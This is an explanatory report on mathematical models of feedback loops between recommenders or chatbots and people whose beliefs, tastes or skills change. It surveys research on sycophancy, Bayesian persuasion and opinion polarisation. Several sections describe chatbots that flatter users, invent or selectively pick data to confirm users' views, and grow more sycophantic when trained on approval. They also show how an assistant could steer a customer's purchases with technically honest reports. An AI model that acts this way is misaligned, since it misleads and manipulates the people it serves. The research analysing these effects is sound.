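# Formal models of repeated interaction between algorithms and people whose beliefs or behaviour change

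## Writing down the loop between an algorithm and a person

An interaction model is a mathematical description of how an algorithm's outputs change a person's internal state, and how the person's behaviour then changes the algorithm. The algorithm can be a recommender system that picks videos or a chatbot that answers questions, and it interacts with the same person many times. Ordinary machine learning treats that person as a source of data whose tastes and beliefs stay fixed while the system estimates them. This simplification is harmless for a single click, but it is much less safe over a year of daily use, because the outputs have time to change those tastes and beliefs.

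The mathematics comes from control engineering, economics, psychology and machine learning, and the combination is fairly new. Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, described software agents whose reward depends on what the user does, so the agent gains by steering the user. Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI coevolution*, described a loop on large platforms in which users' choices become training data, the trained recommender influences later choices, and those choices feed the next round of training. They found only a few studies that model this loop, compared with many that measure the influence of recommendations in one direction.

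### The parts of the model

Most of the models can be written in one form. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) defines an interaction model as a coupled dynamical system. A dynamical system is a set of quantities that change from round to round by a stated rule, given some input. Two such systems are coupled when the output of each is the input of the other.

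The person's half has two equations:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), a(t), w(t))

y(t) = g(x(t), a(t), w(t))

Here x(t) is the person's state in round t. It includes anything about the person that the algorithm can change and that affects later behaviour or judgement, such as a belief, a taste or a skill. The action a(t) is the algorithm's video, reply or suggestion. The update rule f gives the next state, and the observation rule g gives the visible behaviour y(t), such as a click or a typed answer. The term w(t) stands for everything else that happens to the person, including chance.

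The algorithm's half has the same shape. It has a state z(t), which might be an estimate of the person's interests or the weights of a neural network, and two rules:

a(t) = π(z(t))

z(t+1) = h(z(t), a(t), y(t))

The policy π is the function the algorithm uses to choose an action from what it has observed. After the person responds, the function h updates the algorithm's state. In each round, the algorithm acts, the person responds, and the states of both the algorithm and the person change.

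Modellers can specify the algorithm's half of the loop in very different ways, and they don't always make clear which one they have chosen. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) compares three versions for writers who use a language model. In the first, the model's style is fixed and only the writers' style drifts. In the second, the writers' drifting style feeds back into a model that they all share. In the third, each writer has a personal model, and a parameter between 0 and 1 sets how much that model learns from its own writer rather than from everyone. The first version has effectively no h, but it still counts as an interaction model because the writers change.

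*Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?* fills in the person's half for a chatbot. In *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?* (2025) the user's state is what the user currently knows about a question. The user turns that knowledge into a prompt, the system replies, and the user's next state depends on the present state, the reply and the surrounding circumstances. (Other models replace the single person with a whole population, whose make-up is then the state.)

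### When the person does not change

Dean and colleagues' definition requires the algorithm's output to affect the person's state. Formally, there must be some state x and two actions a and a′ for which f gives different next states. If no such pair exists, the model describes a system learning about a fixed person.

A feedback loop can exist even when the person never changes. Suppose a viewer's tastes are fixed. The recommender shows some videos, records the clicks, revises its estimate and shows different videos. Its data depend on its own past choices, and its errors can compound, but only its estimate, z, changes. Dean and colleagues leave such models out of their survey for this reason, and *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) says the loop in such studies is not closed. A model in which the person changes only for outside reasons, such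 as ageing or the seasons, also fails the test.

*A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (Leqi, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that tested the assumption that people's tastes stay fixed. In sessions shorter than 30 minutes, paid online workers read comics from five series and rated each on a nine-point scale. Two groups saw every series the same number of times but in a different order, which could not matter if tastes were fixed. The mean rating of one series nevertheless differed by 0.57 points between the groups (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.84).

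That is decent evidence against modelling the person as fixed. However, the researchers picked comics partly because few people have strong feelings about them beforehand, so the effect may be smaller for music or politics. A shift in ratings could also come from the observation rule instead of the state, for instance if readers score each comic against the one before it.

### A worked example: boredom

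Dean and colleagues illustrate their definition with a viewer who gets bored. The state x is the viewer's attention span, the action a is the quality of the recommended video, and y is watch time. Attention fades by half each round and good videos restore it:

x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + a(t)

y(t) = a(t) x(t)

If attention starts at x = 1 and quality stays at a = 1, attention in the next round is 0.5 × 1 + 1 = 1.5, then 0.5 × 1.5 + 1 = 1.75, then 1.875, and it keeps rising towards 2. Watch time takes the same values because quality is 1. At 2, the half of attention that fades equals the amount the video restores, so attention and watch time stop changing.

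Now an analyst arrives, sees steady watch time of 2 at quality 1, and concludes that attention is simply 2. The analyst's model is y = 2a. The platform then halves quality to save money, and the two models part ways:

| Rounds since the cut | Attention | Watch time | Fixed-attention prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.625 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.125 | 0.563 | 1 |
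| Long run | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The fixed-attention model is off by a factor of two in the long run, but it is exactly right in the first round after the cut, because attention has not yet fallen. A test that compares the two quality levels for a single round would therefore confirm the wrong model. So would any amount of steady data from before the cut, since both models give 2 there.

So far quality has been constant, and only the person has changed. Suppose instead that quality starts at 1 and the recommender then sets it each round to half the previous round's watch time, perhaps because budgets follow engagement. If attention starts at 2, nothing changes. If attention starts at 1, watch time runs 1, 0.75, 0.47, 0.23 and continues to fall towards zero, even though the viewer follows the same rule that raised watch time to 2 when quality was constant. If attention starts slightly above 2,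 watch time grows without limit, which is a defect of the equations because the hours in a day are limited.

Opinions give another case where the outcome depends on the combination of the two rules. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, model an opinion x between 0 and 1 that moves a fraction α of the way towards whatever content the person sees. With α = 0.2, if two people start at 0.52 and 0.48 and see the same content for five rounds, the gap between them shrinks from 0.04 to about 0.013. If the recommender instead shows content at 1 to anyone above 0.5 and content at 0 to everyone else, they reach 0.84 and 0.16 after five rounds. The people follow the same averaging rule in both cases, but their opinions polarise when the recommender matches content to them.

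### Tools the models share

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence:

P(hypothesis | evidence) = P(evidence | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(evidence)

Suppose a recommender starts with a probability of 0.5 that a viewer is a chess fan. Fans click on a chess video with probability 0.6, and other people with probability 0.2. By Bayes' rule, one click raises the probability that the viewer is a fan to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75, and a second raises it to 0.9. The probability before the evidence is the prior, and the probability after it is the posterior. Thompson sampling, one of the algorithms that Leqi and colleagues ran on their comics readers, also uses Bayes' rule. It keeps a belief about the rating each series would get, draws one value at random from each belief, recommends the series with the highest draw, and uses the reader's rating to update its belief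 about that series. In the notation above, the beliefs are z, the draw-and-pick step is π and Bayes' rule is h. A modeller can also use Bayes' rule to describe how people learn from an algorithm's output.

The chess calculation assumed that the viewer's interest in chess doesn't change. If each chess video turns one in five indifferent viewers into fans, the recommender should first raise its probability that the viewer is a fan from 0.75 to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.80, then apply Bayes' rule to the second click, which gives 0.92. *Know You Before You Speak* (2026) uses these two steps in a chatbot. The chatbot holds a belief about the user's unobserved state, predicts how its last reply changed that state, corrects the prediction using the user's next message, and chooses replies based on the future user states it expects.

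A Markov decision process is the standard model of choosing actions over time. It has states, actions, a rule for how the next state depends on the present state and action, and a reward for each round. The decision maker wants a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards over the horizon, the number of future rounds it takes into account. Many papers instead use a discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies each reward once for every round of delay. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything from the past that affects the future. In the basic version, the decision maker observes the state (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). When the state is hidden, the model is a partially observable Markov decision process, and the decision maker has to act on a belief about the state. For the algorithm, the person is the environment, and the person's state is usually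 hidden. The boredom example is an exception, because a recommender that knows the quality of its videos can calculate attention by dividing watch time by quality.

A cost for quality turns that example into a decision problem and shows what the horizon does. Let the platform choose each round between quality 0.5, which is free, and quality 1, which costs 1.2 units of watch time. Attention starts at 2. A myopic platform, one that considers only the present round, compares 2 − 1.2 = 0.8 with 1 and picks low quality. It does so every round and ends up with 0.5 per round. A platform that always pays for high quality gets 0.8 per round for ever. Looking just two rounds ahead already changes the first choice: high then low earns 0.8 + 1 = 1.8, against 1 + 0.75 = 1.75 for low twice. (The reward function stays the same throughout here; letting the algorithm change it takes a further extension.)

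Decision processes have one decision maker. When the person also chooses with an eye to results, the model becomes a game. A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most, given what the other player does. At a Nash equilibrium every player's strategy is a best response to the others'. Commitment can change the result a great deal, as Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, shows with a small game. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff, the second the column player's:

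| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both choose at the same time, Up gives the row player a higher payoff whatever the column player does. The column player knows this and picks Left, so the row player gets 1. If the row player instead commits to Down first and the column player sees this, the best response is Right, and the row player gets 2. The row player can do better still by committing to a random mix. With Down at probability 0.51 and Up at 0.49, Right remains the best response, and the row player's expected payoff is 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. As the probability of Down falls towards 0.5, the expected payoff approaches 2.5. This limit is the row player's Stackelberg value, which is the most a player can get by committing to a strategy to which the other responds optimally.

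Announcing Down without being bound to it achieves nothing, because the column player knows that the row player would gain by switching to Up afterwards. Conitzer requires that the leader cannot back out and that the follower sees the commitment before moving. Models that treat an algorithm as the leader assume both. These assumptions nearly hold when the operator publishes a ranking rule and seldom changes it, but not when the operator adjusts the rule privately every week, which leaves the person with nothing definite to respond to.

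### What the model is for

Before writing any equations, the analyst has to decide what the model is for. Dean and colleagues distinguish four uses. An analyst can use a model to specify the interaction in enough detail to build a simulator, to monitor a live system by identifying quantities to estimate, to anticipate the effects of a change in the algorithm or its users, or to help control the outcome through a better algorithm or a rule imposed from outside.

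They also name four ways in which models differ. Style is the discipline a model borrows from, such as nonlinear dynamics, psychology or game theory. Granularity is how much of the model the author spells out, from a bare list of inputs and outputs to exact formulas. Complexity is how many variables the model has and how intricate its rules are. Measurability is how well the model's quantities can be estimated from real data. A model can be granular without being complex. The boredom example is fully granular, because every function is written out, but it is also about as simple as a model can be.

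Which of these matters depends on the use. The last column of the table replaces the 0.5 in the boredom example with a carry-over rate c, the share of attention that remains from one round to the next.

| Use | What matters most | In the boredom example |
|---|---|---|
| Specify | Granularity | The simulator also needs random variation, a ceiling on watch time and a rule for when the viewer leaves |
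| Monitor | Measurability; a style that fits the behaviour to be tracked | If the equations hold, watch time and quality from two successive rounds are enough to work out c |
| Anticipate | Simplicity; a style that fits the suspected cause | Halving quality cuts long-run watch time to a quarter, for any c below 1 |
| Control | Measurability and simplicity; formulas that survive being slightly wrong | Whether high quality is worth its cost depends on c |

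The same two equations do well in one of the last two rows and badly in the other. Long-run attention is a/(1 − c), so long-run watch time is a²/(1 − c). Halving the quality therefore cuts long-run watch time to a quarter whether c is 0.1 or 0.9, and someone who only wants to warn the platform about cost-cutting doesn't need to know c. (The fraction would be different under an observation rule other than watch time being quality times attention.) But the more profitable quality level depends on c. With the cost of 1.2 from before, high quality earns more in the long run if c is above 0.375 and less if c is below it. A platform that takes c to be 0.5 when it is really 0.2 will choose high quality and earn 0.05 per round, when low quality would have earned 0.31.

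A model built for one use can fail in another. A simple model written to anticipate polarisation makes a poor training simulator, because a learning algorithm will exploit whatever the model leaves out. In the boredom example, it would exploit the missing ceiling and drive watch time to infinity. The risk is real because, as Dean and colleagues found in their 2024 survey of content recommendation, most models served to anticipate or control effects on society, and few to specify or monitor interactions. Anyone borrowing an update rule from that literature should first check whether it was ever fitted to data from people.

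### What a model has to settle

Seven questions cover most of what a reader needs to know to judge an interaction model. If the person who built the model cannot answer one of them, they have usually made an assumption without noticing.

- What changes in the person? One number is often too few. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, suggest separate entries for competence, judgement, reliance, motivation, bias and agency. They cite an experiment in which medical students trained with an AI that was accurate on most cases and systematically wrong on one type. Later, without the AI, the students were slightly more accurate on some cases and repeated its error on others. A single score for skill would let the two effects cancel.

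- How fast does each side change? *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) notes that a chatbot can pick up a stated preference within one conversation, while users take much longer to learn how to work with it and to form routines. If one side is far slower, a model of a short period can hold it fixed. A model of a year cannot.

- Does the change revert? In the boredom example the effect of any one video halves each round, and about 3% of it is left after five. Some of the models in Dean and colleagues' survey make enjoyment depend on how often the person has ever seen an item, which never goes down. Others use the time since the last showing, so that a rest restores the pleasure. Evidence on this needs a comparison group. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out that a gap between two groups can close because the first group slipped back or because the second caught up.

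- What does the person know about the algorithm? At one extreme the person reacts to content and has no idea that anything selected it. A naive user updates correctly on what the algorithm says but does not allow for how the algorithm selects it. At the other extreme the person knows the policy and plays a best response to it.

- How far ahead does each side look? The two horizons are separate choices, and a far-sighted platform facing a myopic person is a common pairing. Constraints have horizons as well. De Pasquale and colleagues distinguish fairness in every single recommendation from fairness over a longer stretch of time, and argue that enforcing it at every step can cost more engagement in the short run.

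- What does the analyst observe? Pedreschi and colleagues ask for three records from each turn of the loop: what the system recommended, how the person reacted, and how the platform retrained the system on those reactions. Typical data sets have only the reactions. What people produce with an assistant's help is also weak evidence about their own state. In a classroom experiment that Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed, AI tutoring raised scores on assisted practice substantially, with no detectable gain on the unaided exam that followed.

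- Whose evaluation counts? The platform may care about watch time and the viewer about an evening well spent, and the viewer's own verdict may differ before and after the algorithm has changed them. The boredom equations take a viewer from an attention span of 1 to an attention span of 2. Nothing in them settles whether that viewer is better off.

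## Modelling a person whose beliefs change

When an algorithm supplies information, the part of the person's state that matters most is often a belief, meaning the probability the person gives to some claim. The usual update rule is Bayes' rule. To apply it, the person has to judge how likely a given report would be if the claim were true and how likely if it were false, and both depend on how the algorithm chooses what to report. The modeller therefore has to decide what the person knows about that choice. An informed user knows the selection rule and allows for it, while a naive user does not. (Some models instead have a receiver who learns by trial and error which reports to act on.)

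### The informed user

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) analysed the informed case with a prosecutor and a judge. The judge initially thinks a defendant is guilty with probability 0.3 and convicts if that probability reaches 0.5. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor designs the investigation but must report its result honestly, and the judge knows the design.

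Of 100 such defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. Without an investigation, the judge acquits all of them, and with a perfect investigation, the judge convicts only the 30 who are guilty. The prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge works out that an incriminated defendant is guilty with probability 30/60 = 0.5, and convicts. The judge therefore convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, despite reasoning correctly.

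The judge's average belief is still 0.3, since their belief is 0.5 in 60 cases and 0 in the other 40. The average stays the same under any selection rule the judge knows, because a judge who expected a report to raise their belief in guilt on average should already hold the higher belief. This also limits what the prosecutor can achieve, because beliefs that average 0.3 can be 0.5 or higher in at most 0.3/0.5 = 60% of cases.

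A person who fully knows the rule can therefore still be harmed, even though their beliefs don't drift on average. Half of the people the judge convicts are innocent. The judge reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, the same as with no investigation, while a perfect investigation would have given 100. A shopping assistant could do the same to a customer who buys whenever a product is at least 50% likely to suit them. If 30% of products suit the customer, the assistant can sell 60% of them with recommendations that the customer interprets correctly.

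As in Conitzer's game, this works only because the prosecutor is committed to the design. A prosecutor who could change it afterwards would incriminate everyone, and a judge who foresaw this would ignore the report.

A similar limit applies to long conversations. Suppose a user starts at even odds on a false claim, updates by Bayes' rule, and correctly accounts for how the algorithm selects its reports. The user's odds on the false claim vary, but their expected value stays at 1. Since odds can't fall below zero, they can reach 99 to 1 in at most one in 99 conversations, whatever the algorithm's policy. If far more users than that become certain of something false, they must be misjudging the algorithm's selection or not updating by Bayes' rule.

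### The naive user

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, modelled a user who makes that misjudgement. They wanted to explain cases where long chatbot conversations left people certain of outlandish things, such as having made a fundamental mathematical discovery. A support group, the Human Line Project, had documented almost 300 such cases. The suspected cause is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to say things that support the user's stated view.

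The model concerns one false claim, for example that vaccines are dangerous. Let x be the probability the user assigns to it. Each round has four steps.

1. The user voices an opinion, y. With probability x the user speaks for the false claim, and otherwise for the truth.
2. The chatbot privately draws two data points, such as two news headlines. Each one points to the truth with probability 0.6 and to the false claim with probability 0.4.
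3. The chatbot chooses a report, a. With probability s it picks whatever best supports the opinion the user just voiced, and may invent it. Otherwise it picks one of its two data points at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates x by Bayes' rule, as if every report were a true data point picked at random.

The chatbot only supports the latest message, so it does not aim to convince anyone. The parameter s is its degree of sycophancy. Chandra and colleagues cite tests that put s between 50% and 70% for leading models, a range they offer as an order of magnitude.

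Each report multiplies or divides the user's odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Ten reports in a row for the false claim raise even odds to 1.5¹⁰, about 58 to 1, or a probability of 98%. Twelve raise it above 99%. Each report is weak evidence, and the user updates on it correctly given their assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of eleven values of s, starting each user at x = 0.5. They counted the users who ever reached 99% confidence in the false claim. The rate was very low with an impartial chatbot and significantly higher at s = 0.1. At s = 1 it was one half, because a chatbot that always agrees amplifies whichever opinion the user happens to voice first.

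The rules are simple enough to solve exactly for a conversation of unlimited length, and the table gives the results. The rates are higher than they would be if the conversation stopped after 100 rounds, especially at low s, where beliefs change slowly.

| Degree of sycophancy, s | False certainty if the chatbot may invent data | False certainty if it may report only true data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
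| 0.2 | 9% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 44% | 12% |
| 1 | 50% | 15% |

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that made up reports at random, without regard to the user's opinion. It misled fewer users than the sycophantic one at every value of s above zero, so invention alone does not explain the middle column. At s = 0.5, with no limit on length, the random chatbot would bring 9% of users to false certainty, against 31% for the sycophantic one. Random errors tend to cancel out, whereas sycophantic errors push the user's next message in the same direction, and that message then shapes the next report.

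The model also has a threshold at s = 1/6. Above it, some users stay wrong permanently. Below it, the evidence eventually corrects every user, even those who have been badly misled for a while. The threshold can be derived from the case of a user who is already almost certain of the false claim and therefore nearly always voices it. A sycophantic reply moves this user one step further into error. An impartial reply moves the user one step further with probability 0.4 and one step back with probability 0.6, which averages to 0.2 of a step back. The expected movement into error is therefore s − 0.2(1 − s), which is positive when s is above 1/6.

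### True data and suspicious users

Preventing the chatbot from inventing data greatly reduces the rate of false certainty, but the rate still rises with s. In the last column of the table, a sycophantic reply must be one of the two data points the chatbot actually drew, so it can support the false claim only when at least one of those points does. Chandra and colleagues found that the rate of false certainty was still significantly above the impartial baseline even at s = 0.1.

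How much a rule against false statements helps depends on the assumed number of data points to choose from in each round. With two, the threshold for lasting error rises from 1/6 to about 0.42. With five, it is only 0.19, because some true fact nearly always suits the user. The rule therefore protects people least on subjects with many facts to pick from, which include most subjects people argue about.

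The other remedy is to warn the user. Suppose the user knows that half of all replies are sycophantic. A report that agrees with the user's opinion now multiplies the odds by only 0.8/0.7, about 1.14, since the chatbot would often have agreed anyway. Ten agreeing reports raise the user's confidence from 50% to 79%, instead of to 98%. A report that contradicts the user still has a factor of 1.5, because sycophantic replies never contradict the user.

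Chandra and colleagues' suspicious user doesn't know s in advance. This user starts out thinking every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and learns about the chatbot and the claim together. Suspicious users had much lower rates of false certainty than naive users at every s. Their rate was still significantly above the impartial baseline for s between 0.1 and 0.5, and declined from 0.6 upwards, where constant agreement makes the chatbot's bias easier to detect. When the chatbot could report only true data, the rate kept rising with s, and suspicious users did worse than with a chatbot that invented data. Chandra and colleagues think this is because selective truth leaves fewer statistical traces.

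These results are less alarming than they sound. The limit of one in 99 still applies to the suspicious user on average, across all the values of s that the user considered possible. The rate can exceed the limit at some values only if it is lower at others. The large numbers in the table are for users with a false belief about the chatbot, so the "ideal Bayesians" of the title reason correctly from an important premise that is false. However, even small rates matter with this many users, because 0.1% of a billion people is a million.

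*Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites evidence that people are unlikely to notice sycophancy, which favours the naive model as the more realistic one. People who do notice it don't always discount it. Chandra and colleagues mention two men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy during their delusions but kept spiralling. The informed user needs a full probability model, which is much more than a suspicion.

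### Data drawn from the user's own hypothesis

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, reached a related conclusion with a milder kind of sycophancy. Their chatbot generates data as if the user's stated hypothesis were true, rather than choosing the most flattering report. With the vaccine example's probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, such a chatbot would still contradict the user 40% of the time.

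Even so, the user learns nothing about the world. The argument takes one line. Let P(h) be the user's belief in hypothesis h and P(d) the probability the user gives to seeing data d. The user voices each hypothesis with the probability they give it, and the chatbot draws data from the voiced hypothesis, so data d arrive with probability exactly P(d). The average belief in h after the update is then

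Σ [P(d | h) P(h) / P(d)] × P(d) = P(h)

where the sum runs over all possible data. The two P(d) terms cancel, and the average belief stays where it was. The same holds in every later round.

Individual users' beliefs do change, though, because each user sees mutually consistent data and grows more confident. If the data are enough to distinguish the hypotheses, a user who initially gives the truth a probability of 0.3 has a 0.3 probability of becoming certain of it and a 0.7 probability of becoming certain of something false. With data from the real world, the same user would become certain of the truth.

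The judge's average belief in guilt also stayed the same, but that average covered guilty and innocent defendants together. The reports did carry information, since the judge's belief in guilt rose from 0.3 to 0.5 among the guilty and fell to about 0.21 on average among the innocent. For Batista and Griffiths' user, the average stays the same whichever hypothesis is true, because the truth has no influence on what the chatbot shows. The meaning of "beliefs do not drift on average" in a paper therefore depends on what the average covers.

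Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of a classic puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to find the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. Most people guess a narrower rule, such as numbers that go up by two. In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A chatbot supplied the second and third sequences, and the researchers varied its instructions.

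| Chatbot's instructions | Found the rule | Change in confidence, first to third round |
|---|---|---|
| Show sequences that fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| None about which sequences to show | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Show sequences that break the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Show random even numbers from a list | 29.5% | −56.8 |

If someone guesses "goes up by two", 8-10-12 fits the guess and 2-8-14 breaks it. Both sequences obey the true rule, so these instructions never required the chatbot to give false data. In a fifth group, the chatbot praised participants' thinking but had no instructions about the sequences, and 11.8% of participants found the rule.

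The ordinary chatbot, GPT-5.1, had much the same effect as the one told to confirm guesses, and random sequences led to five times as many discoveries. This is good evidence that a chatbot can pick examples in a way that leaves people overconfident. The evidence on discovery is weaker. The difference in discovery rates between confirming and disconfirming sequences (8.4% and 14.1%) was not statistically significant. More people dropped out before the last rating in the random group (16.1%) than in the confirming group (1.8%), which may have distorted the random group's average. Nobody did the puzzle without a chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have been better off alone.

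### When sycophancy responds to the user

In the models so far, the person changes but the chatbot's degree of sycophancy, s, stays fixed. Gallacher (2026) lets s change too. According to the summary in *Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026), sycophancy in his model responds to the user's satisfaction, which speeds up the spiral and can produce sycophancy that nobody built in. In this report's notation, s becomes part of the algorithm's state z. Training on user approval is one way sycophancy could come to depend on satisfaction in practice.

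The coupling matters because it can push s past the threshold of 1/6. At s = 0.1, a user who is nearly certain of the false claim drifts back towards the truth by an average of 0.08 of a step per round. If satisfied users push s up to 0.2, the same user drifts towards the false claim by an average of 0.04 of a step per round. This modest change in the chatbot turns a temporary error into a lasting one, and an audit on the chatbot's first day would have found s below the threshold.

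*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), by the same three researchers as *Teacher Knows It Best*, describes the tipping point with a continuous equation instead of separate rounds. Write L for the logarithm of the user's odds on the delusion, so that L = 0 means even odds. Without noise or any built-in bias, the equation is

dL/dt = βL − 2r sinh(L)

The term βL pushes the belief further in the direction it already leans, and the second term pulls it back, weakly near even odds and very strongly far from them. If β is below 2r, every user's belief returns to even odds. If β is above 2r, even odds become unstable and one stable belief appears on each side, at probabilities of about 0.77 and 0.23 when β = 1 and r = 0.4.

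So this user settles at a firm opinion, whereas Chandra and colleagues' naive user can become certain. The difference comes from the shape of the pull, which the equation assumes. A Bayesian model at least derives the size of each step from what the user thinks a report means. The continuous equation is easier to analyse and extend, but researchers would have to estimate β and r from people before applying its tipping point to a real chatbot.

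### What sycophantic advice does to people

Two large experiments from 2026 seem to have conflicting results. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied advice about personal conflicts. They found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did, then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their past over eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it.

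Participants with the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about one point (25%) more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and were half a point (10%) less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the two experiments with imagined conflicts, where ratings of being in the right were 43% to 62% higher and willingness to repair was 21% to 28% lower. Telling participants that the advice came from an AI instead of a person made them trust it less but did not weaken its influence. This is a concern for models that treat a warned user as an informed one, since general distrust of the source evidently did not lead people to correct for its slant.

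Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, ran a broader test with about 1,500 people, who each faced ten of 30 decision problems, including investing, sharing money, estimating taxes and judging a policy. After reading a problem, participants said which way they were leaning. They then decided without a chat, after chatting for about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot, or after chatting with one told to be more supportive. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic: 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the participant's leaning.

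People who leaned opposite ways ended up closer together after talking to the chatbot, though one might expect them to end up further apart if they took its answers at face value. Without a chat, the gap between their average choices was 1.03 standard deviations, and the ordinary chatbot reduced it by 0.22. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted that the gap would widen. People also became more accurate on problems with a correct answer.

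Much of the disagreement comes from what each team compared. Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval and had no group without a chatbot. (They tried neutral replies, but people often read them as approval.) Their result therefore shows the effect of sycophancy relative to criticism, but not whether people would have been better off with no advice. Conlon and Schwardmann included a group without a chatbot. When they compared their two chatbots, they too found that sycophancy pushes people towards their initial leaning. The more supportive chatbot, with 77% of its considerations on the user's side, reduced the gap by only 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero.

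Conlon and Schwardmann explain the convergence with a short model. Two users start with best guesses that are a distance G apart. The chatbot has useful information of its own, but shifts its message by an amount b towards whichever side the user leans. Users expect a shift of b̂, subtract it, and give what is left a weight λ. The change in the gap is then

λ[2(b − b̂) − G]

If users correctly anticipate the chatbot's slant, b and b̂ cancel and the gap shrinks by λG, however sycophantic the chatbot is. With G = 1.03, the measured reduction of 0.22 implies a weight λ of about 0.21. If users give the more supportive chatbot the same weight, its slant must exceed what they expected by about 0.44 standard deviations.

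Convergence alone is also weak evidence that users discount the slant, because the formula implies that even completely naive users (b̂ = 0) move closer together as long as b is less than half of G. The information both sides receive then outweighs the slant. Better evidence for discounting is that people who use AI at least weekly converged more than others (p = 0.02), as they should if experience teaches them what slant to expect. But frequent users may differ from other people in many ways.

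How well discounting can work also depends on the form a message takes. In Conlon and Schwardmann's model a message is a number, and a user who knows the slant can subtract it and recover everything the chatbot knew. In Chandra and colleagues' model a report can only favour one of two answers. If the chatbot always agrees with the user, even a user who knows this learns nothing from its reports. Real advice is somewhere in between. A user can lower an overoptimistic estimate but can't reconstruct an objection that the chatbot never raised.

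The source of the chatbot's information also matters. In most of the 30 decision problems, it had the full description and could add facts or a calculation. In a quarrel, it gets one side from the person who wants support, which is closer to Batista and Griffiths' case, where the data were drawn from the user's own hypothesis. Their number puzzle also had a correct answer, but participants depended on the chatbot for every new example. A modeller should probably expect convergence where the chatbot has relevant information that the user lacks, and entrenchment where it mostly works with what the user has told it.

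The experiments are also relevant to models in which a chatbot's sycophancy depends on user satisfaction. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than disapproving ones and were 13% more willing to return. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, however, found the more supportive chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Satisfaction may therefore rise as a chatbot moves from criticism to moderate support and then level off or fall. If so, a model that assumes more sycophancy always pleases users more would overstate the runaway effect. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other language models and found that all of them favoured the user's side, with no upward trend since 2024.

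Neither experiment followed anyone beyond a single short conversation about each problem or conflict, so they measured roughly one application of the update rule. The spirals that Chandra and colleagues set out to explain build up over weeks. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), which examines logs of such cases, reports that chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages, for instance by telling the user that an idea was worth billions. The belief models above cannot represent such a message, because it is about the user rather than the claim. If such flattery makes people trust their own judgement more, x needs a second entry for that trust, and the weight a person gives to contrary evidence would have to depend on it.

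## Modelling a person whose tastes, habits or skills change

Exposure and practice can change a person without that person reasoning about evidence. People come to like a kind of music after hearing it often, get tired of a series, or lose a skill they no longer use. Models of these changes don't need a prior or likelihoods. The modeller directly specifies how far and in which direction each round moves the person's state, and whether the movement reverses.

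### Opinions that move towards the content

*The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2018) models a reader of a news site whose next opinion is a weighted average of their initial opinion, their latest opinion and the recommended content.

x(t+1) = αx(0) + βx(t) + γa(t), with α + β + γ = 1

Opinions run from −1 to 1. The weights α, β and γ set the influence of the initial opinion, memory and the content, respectively. Suppose α = 0.2, β = 0.6 and γ = 0.2, and the person starts neutral, at 0. The table compares three recommenders.

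| Round | Always shows content at 1 | Matches the current opinion | Stays 0.1 ahead of the opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.036 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0 | 0.067 |
| Long run | 0.50 | 0 | 0.100 |

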